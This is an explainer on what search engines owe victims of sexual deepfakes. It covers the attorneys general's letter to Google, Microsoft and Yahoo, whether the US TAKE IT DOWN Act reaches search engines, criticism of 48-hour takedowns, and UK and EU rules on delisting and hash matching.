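Google first told NBC News that it protects people from explicit content they aren't looking for. That answer doesn't address what a search engine owes the victim when someone is looking for it. In a letter to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo dated 22 August, 47 State Attorneys General (2025) argued that search engines should not simply give such users what they ask for. The signatories were the chief legal officers of 44 US states and three territories.

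The attorneys general compare searches for deepfakes with searches for other dangerous material. Someone who asks a search engine how to build a bomb generally gets government pages, encyclopedia articles and responsible science, and someone who asks about suicide methods gets crisis phone numbers and links to treatment. The companies therefore already overrule users' wishes when they think the information is dangerous enough. When the attorneys general looked at searches for sexual deepfakes and for ways to make them, they found links to both, along with ranked lists of apps. The only warning was that SafeSearch sometimes blurred the thumbnails.

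The 47 officials asked each company to describe what it was doing to demote, restrict or block deepfakes and the tools for making them, and to commit to doing more. They didn't accuse the companies of breaking any law. They began the letter by professing "the utmost respect" for the companies' rights under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, and presented their demands as requests so as not to interfere with those rights. But the officials can sue, which gives their requests more weight than ordinary ones.

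Google announced its StopNCII partnership 26 days later. The partnership meets only part of what they wanted, because hash matching does not address lists of apps.

### How far the comparison holds

The suicide example is the weaker of the two because in that case the search engine is protecting the searcher, who may later be grateful. People who search for deepfakes are usually a danger to someone else, and a helpline can do little for most of them.

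Bomb-making is a closer comparison, and it fits nudify tools well, since in both cases the harm comes when the user acts on what he finds. The case for stepping in is arguably stronger for a finished deepfake than for bomb instructions, because the victim is a particular woman and each new viewer adds to her injury.

The letter is less convincing as evidence because it includes no counts and no breakdown of results by search engine. Seven weeks later, the Danish researchers found no offending results among Bing's first hundred for one general phrase, though other tests that year returned many for other wordings.

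In the attorneys general's bomb example, the encyclopedia and the scientific articles stay in the results, and the same approach to deepfakes would move news and research up. They didn't ask companies to block the words that deepfake sites use. Journalists, researchers and victims' charities use those words too, so blocking them would hide useful pages, including NBC News's own investigation.

Pushing deepfakes down the search results is most likely to hurt victims trying to find out what is online about them, because a deepfake on Google's eighth page is hard to find and report. Ads for paid services can already push removal forms down the results, a problem found by Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. Some of those services don't specialize in this kind of image. Putting help first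 would therefore mean changing where ads appear as well as how pages rank.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

No US law clearly sets out what search engines must do about deepfakes. The closest is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act immediately made it a crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real images. It also gave "covered platforms" a year to set up a removal process.

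To request removal, a victim sends the platform a signed request with her contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a statement of her good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter*.

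These requirements apply to Google Search and Bing only if they count as covered platforms. A covered platform must be open to the public, as both are. It must also either primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content" or publish, curate, host or make available NCII "in the regular course of trade or business".

A search index doesn't fit the forum test well. Much of its content comes from users, but they post it to other websites rather than to Google Search. The business test is harder to judge because it has two plausible readings. It may cover only sites that trade in such images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) leans toward this reading when it refers to websites "in the business of publishing or hosting" them. Or the test may cover any service that makes such images available as a routine part of its operations, in which case NBC News's results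 would be good evidence against both search engines. The FTC's guidance is closer to this second reading. It refers to a business that "regularly publishes, curates, hosts, or furnishes" the material.

The Act excludes broadband providers, email, and services that consist mainly of content the provider has preselected, such as a streaming service. Search engines are not on the list, and "preselected" is an odd word for pages that a crawler collects automatically. But this doesn't settle whether the Act covers search engines, because a service that isn't excluded must still meet one of the two tests.

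Even if the Act covers search engines, it may not reach most of what NBC News found. Its removal process applies to images "published on the covered platform". That arguably includes a thumbnail in Bing's image results, but probably not a link to a video, because the deepfake site publishes the video.

Lawyers differ on whether the Take It Down Act covers search engines. The law professor Jess Miers, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, thinks the Act's definition of a covered platform "likely includes search engines" and that "make available" could extend to links that users supply. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists social media, messaging, image or video sharing, and gaming as likely to be covered. The FTC gives the same examples. Neither list includes search engines, though neither is presented as complete.

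The Congressional Research Service warns that a court could conclude that platforms don't have to remove deepfakes, because the criminal part of the Act distinguishes "digital forgeries" from other intimate images, but the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Act's definitions suggest that deepfakes are covered, and the FTC says they are. The Service also warns that a company could invoke Section 230, the US law that shields online services from much of the liability for other people's content, because Congress did not say which law prevails.

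Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges, so prosecutors could in theory charge a search company with publishing the images. They would have to prove that it did so knowingly, which is difficult when software builds the index. Miers points out that a removal request arguably gives a company that knowledge. Those who only provide access to a site they don't control also have a defense, but the Congressional Research Service says that how it applies to search engines "remains to be seen".

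The week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet and Microsoft, to remind them of their obligations. This doesn't show that the FTC considers Google or Bing covered, because Alphabet also owns YouTube and Microsoft owns Xbox, which are both much clearer cases than a search engine. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, read the definition as applying to each service separately.

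Both companies accept requests to remove search results. Indicator reviewed 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found that Google Search's form had an option for content that falsely shows someone in a sexual act. Bing has its own form. Both companies took such requests before the Act existed, so the forms don't show that either accepts a legal duty. The main change would be a time limit for removals, since Google had not committed to one when British MPs asked in 2024.

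### The case against fast takedowns

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act object mostly to its incentives. *Another Take on the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the Act protects platforms from liability when they remove an image in good faith, but not when they refuse a request in good faith. Unlike US copyright law, the Act has no procedure for the person who posted the material to object and have it restored. It also doesn't require people who request removals to swear to anything under penalty of perjury.

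If a reviewer were 99% sure that a request was bogus, and the FTC penalized every wrongful refusal at the maximum rate, refusing the request would have an expected cost of about $531, while granting it would cost nothing. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who described the result to Indicator as "shoot first, ask questions never", is particularly worried about trans people, sex workers whose material is consensual, and political speech. Trump had told Congress that he would use the law for himself.

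Supporters reply that the law should err toward removal because leaving a genuine image up does so much damage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Memorandum TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) adds that the First Amendment already allows Congress to regulate obscenity and speech that is integral to a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service, the highest courts of six states have upheld state laws against publishing such images. These rulings support the federal Act's criminal part much more than its 48-hour rule, because the Act differs from the state laws mainly in its removal process.

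The objection is weaker than the $531 makes it seem, because the FTC can act only on a failure to "reasonably comply", which leaves some room for honest mistakes. A wrongly delisted page also stays online. But its owner may not notice that it has gone from the results, and Microsoft's experience with bots that report pictures of real events suggests that false requests would be common. The critics' best point is the lack of any appeal, which Congress could add without giving up the deadline.

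### Britain's rules for search services

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on "search services", which the government's *Explanatory memorandum* defines as internet services that are, or include, a search engine.

Google had defended demotion by saying that intimate images were not illegal in the same way as child sexual abuse material. When the Women and Equalities Committee put this to the minister Jess Phillips, she replied that intimate image abuse is illegal and has "the same level in the Act" as terrorism and child abuse. Google and Phillips may have been talking about different things, since possessing child abuse images is itself a crime, whereas Phillips was referring to an offense of sharing intimate images.

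In 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, added a measure for large general search services, which presumably include Google and Bing. Its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) recommends that they compare the photographs and videos people can encounter "in or via search results" with a database of hashes. That wording seems to cover both thumbnails and the linked pages, which Bing's pilot did not cover. Under the measure, companies should check existing material within a reasonable time, and new material before people can find it or as soon as practicable afterward.

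The first time a picture matches a hash that nobody has verified, the company should review the picture before deciding whether to act on it. Hashes from StopNCII will normally be unverified, since the service never sees the images. The company may act on later matches automatically if it is confident enough in the system. It should also have people check a proportion of the matches, and review at least every six months how well the system balances missed images against false matches. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no comparable safeguards.

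The measure took effect on 30 September 2026, which gave Google a legal reason to finish the matching it had announced a year earlier. A company can use other methods if it can prove they work equally well, and Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their global annual revenue for breaking their duties (Ofcom, 2026). Altered videos may still go undetected, because a company may use exact matching for video if its database doesn't support anything better.

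Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) concentrates on adult and messaging services, so search engines don't seem to be its priority. By late October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services.

Parliament has also passed a rule on intimate images. Lord Hanson (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, described it as requiring platforms and search services to remove or "de-index" such images within 48 hours of a report. The rule became law on 29 April 2026 in the Crime and Policing Act, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* confirms that the final version applies to search services.

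The UK government explained that platforms' duty extends to copies that are "substantially the same", so a cropped or flipped picture might count, though it might not under the American rule on identical copies. Platforms must run proportionate systems designed to meet the deadline, so a single late removal probably would not break the law. In September, Ofcom promised to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect the new rule.

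The Crime and Policing Act also makes it an offense to make or supply nudify tools, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. This offense doesn't cover how Google or Bing rank the tools in search results.

### The European Union

The EU's ban on nudification apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026, also targets the apps, but other EU laws cover search results. The right to be forgotten can require Google to delist a page from searches for a person's name. The Digital Services Act also requires very large search engines, such as Google Search and Bing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those related to gender-based violence. It gives the companies considerable choice in how they do this and sets no 48-hour limit for acting on an individual image.
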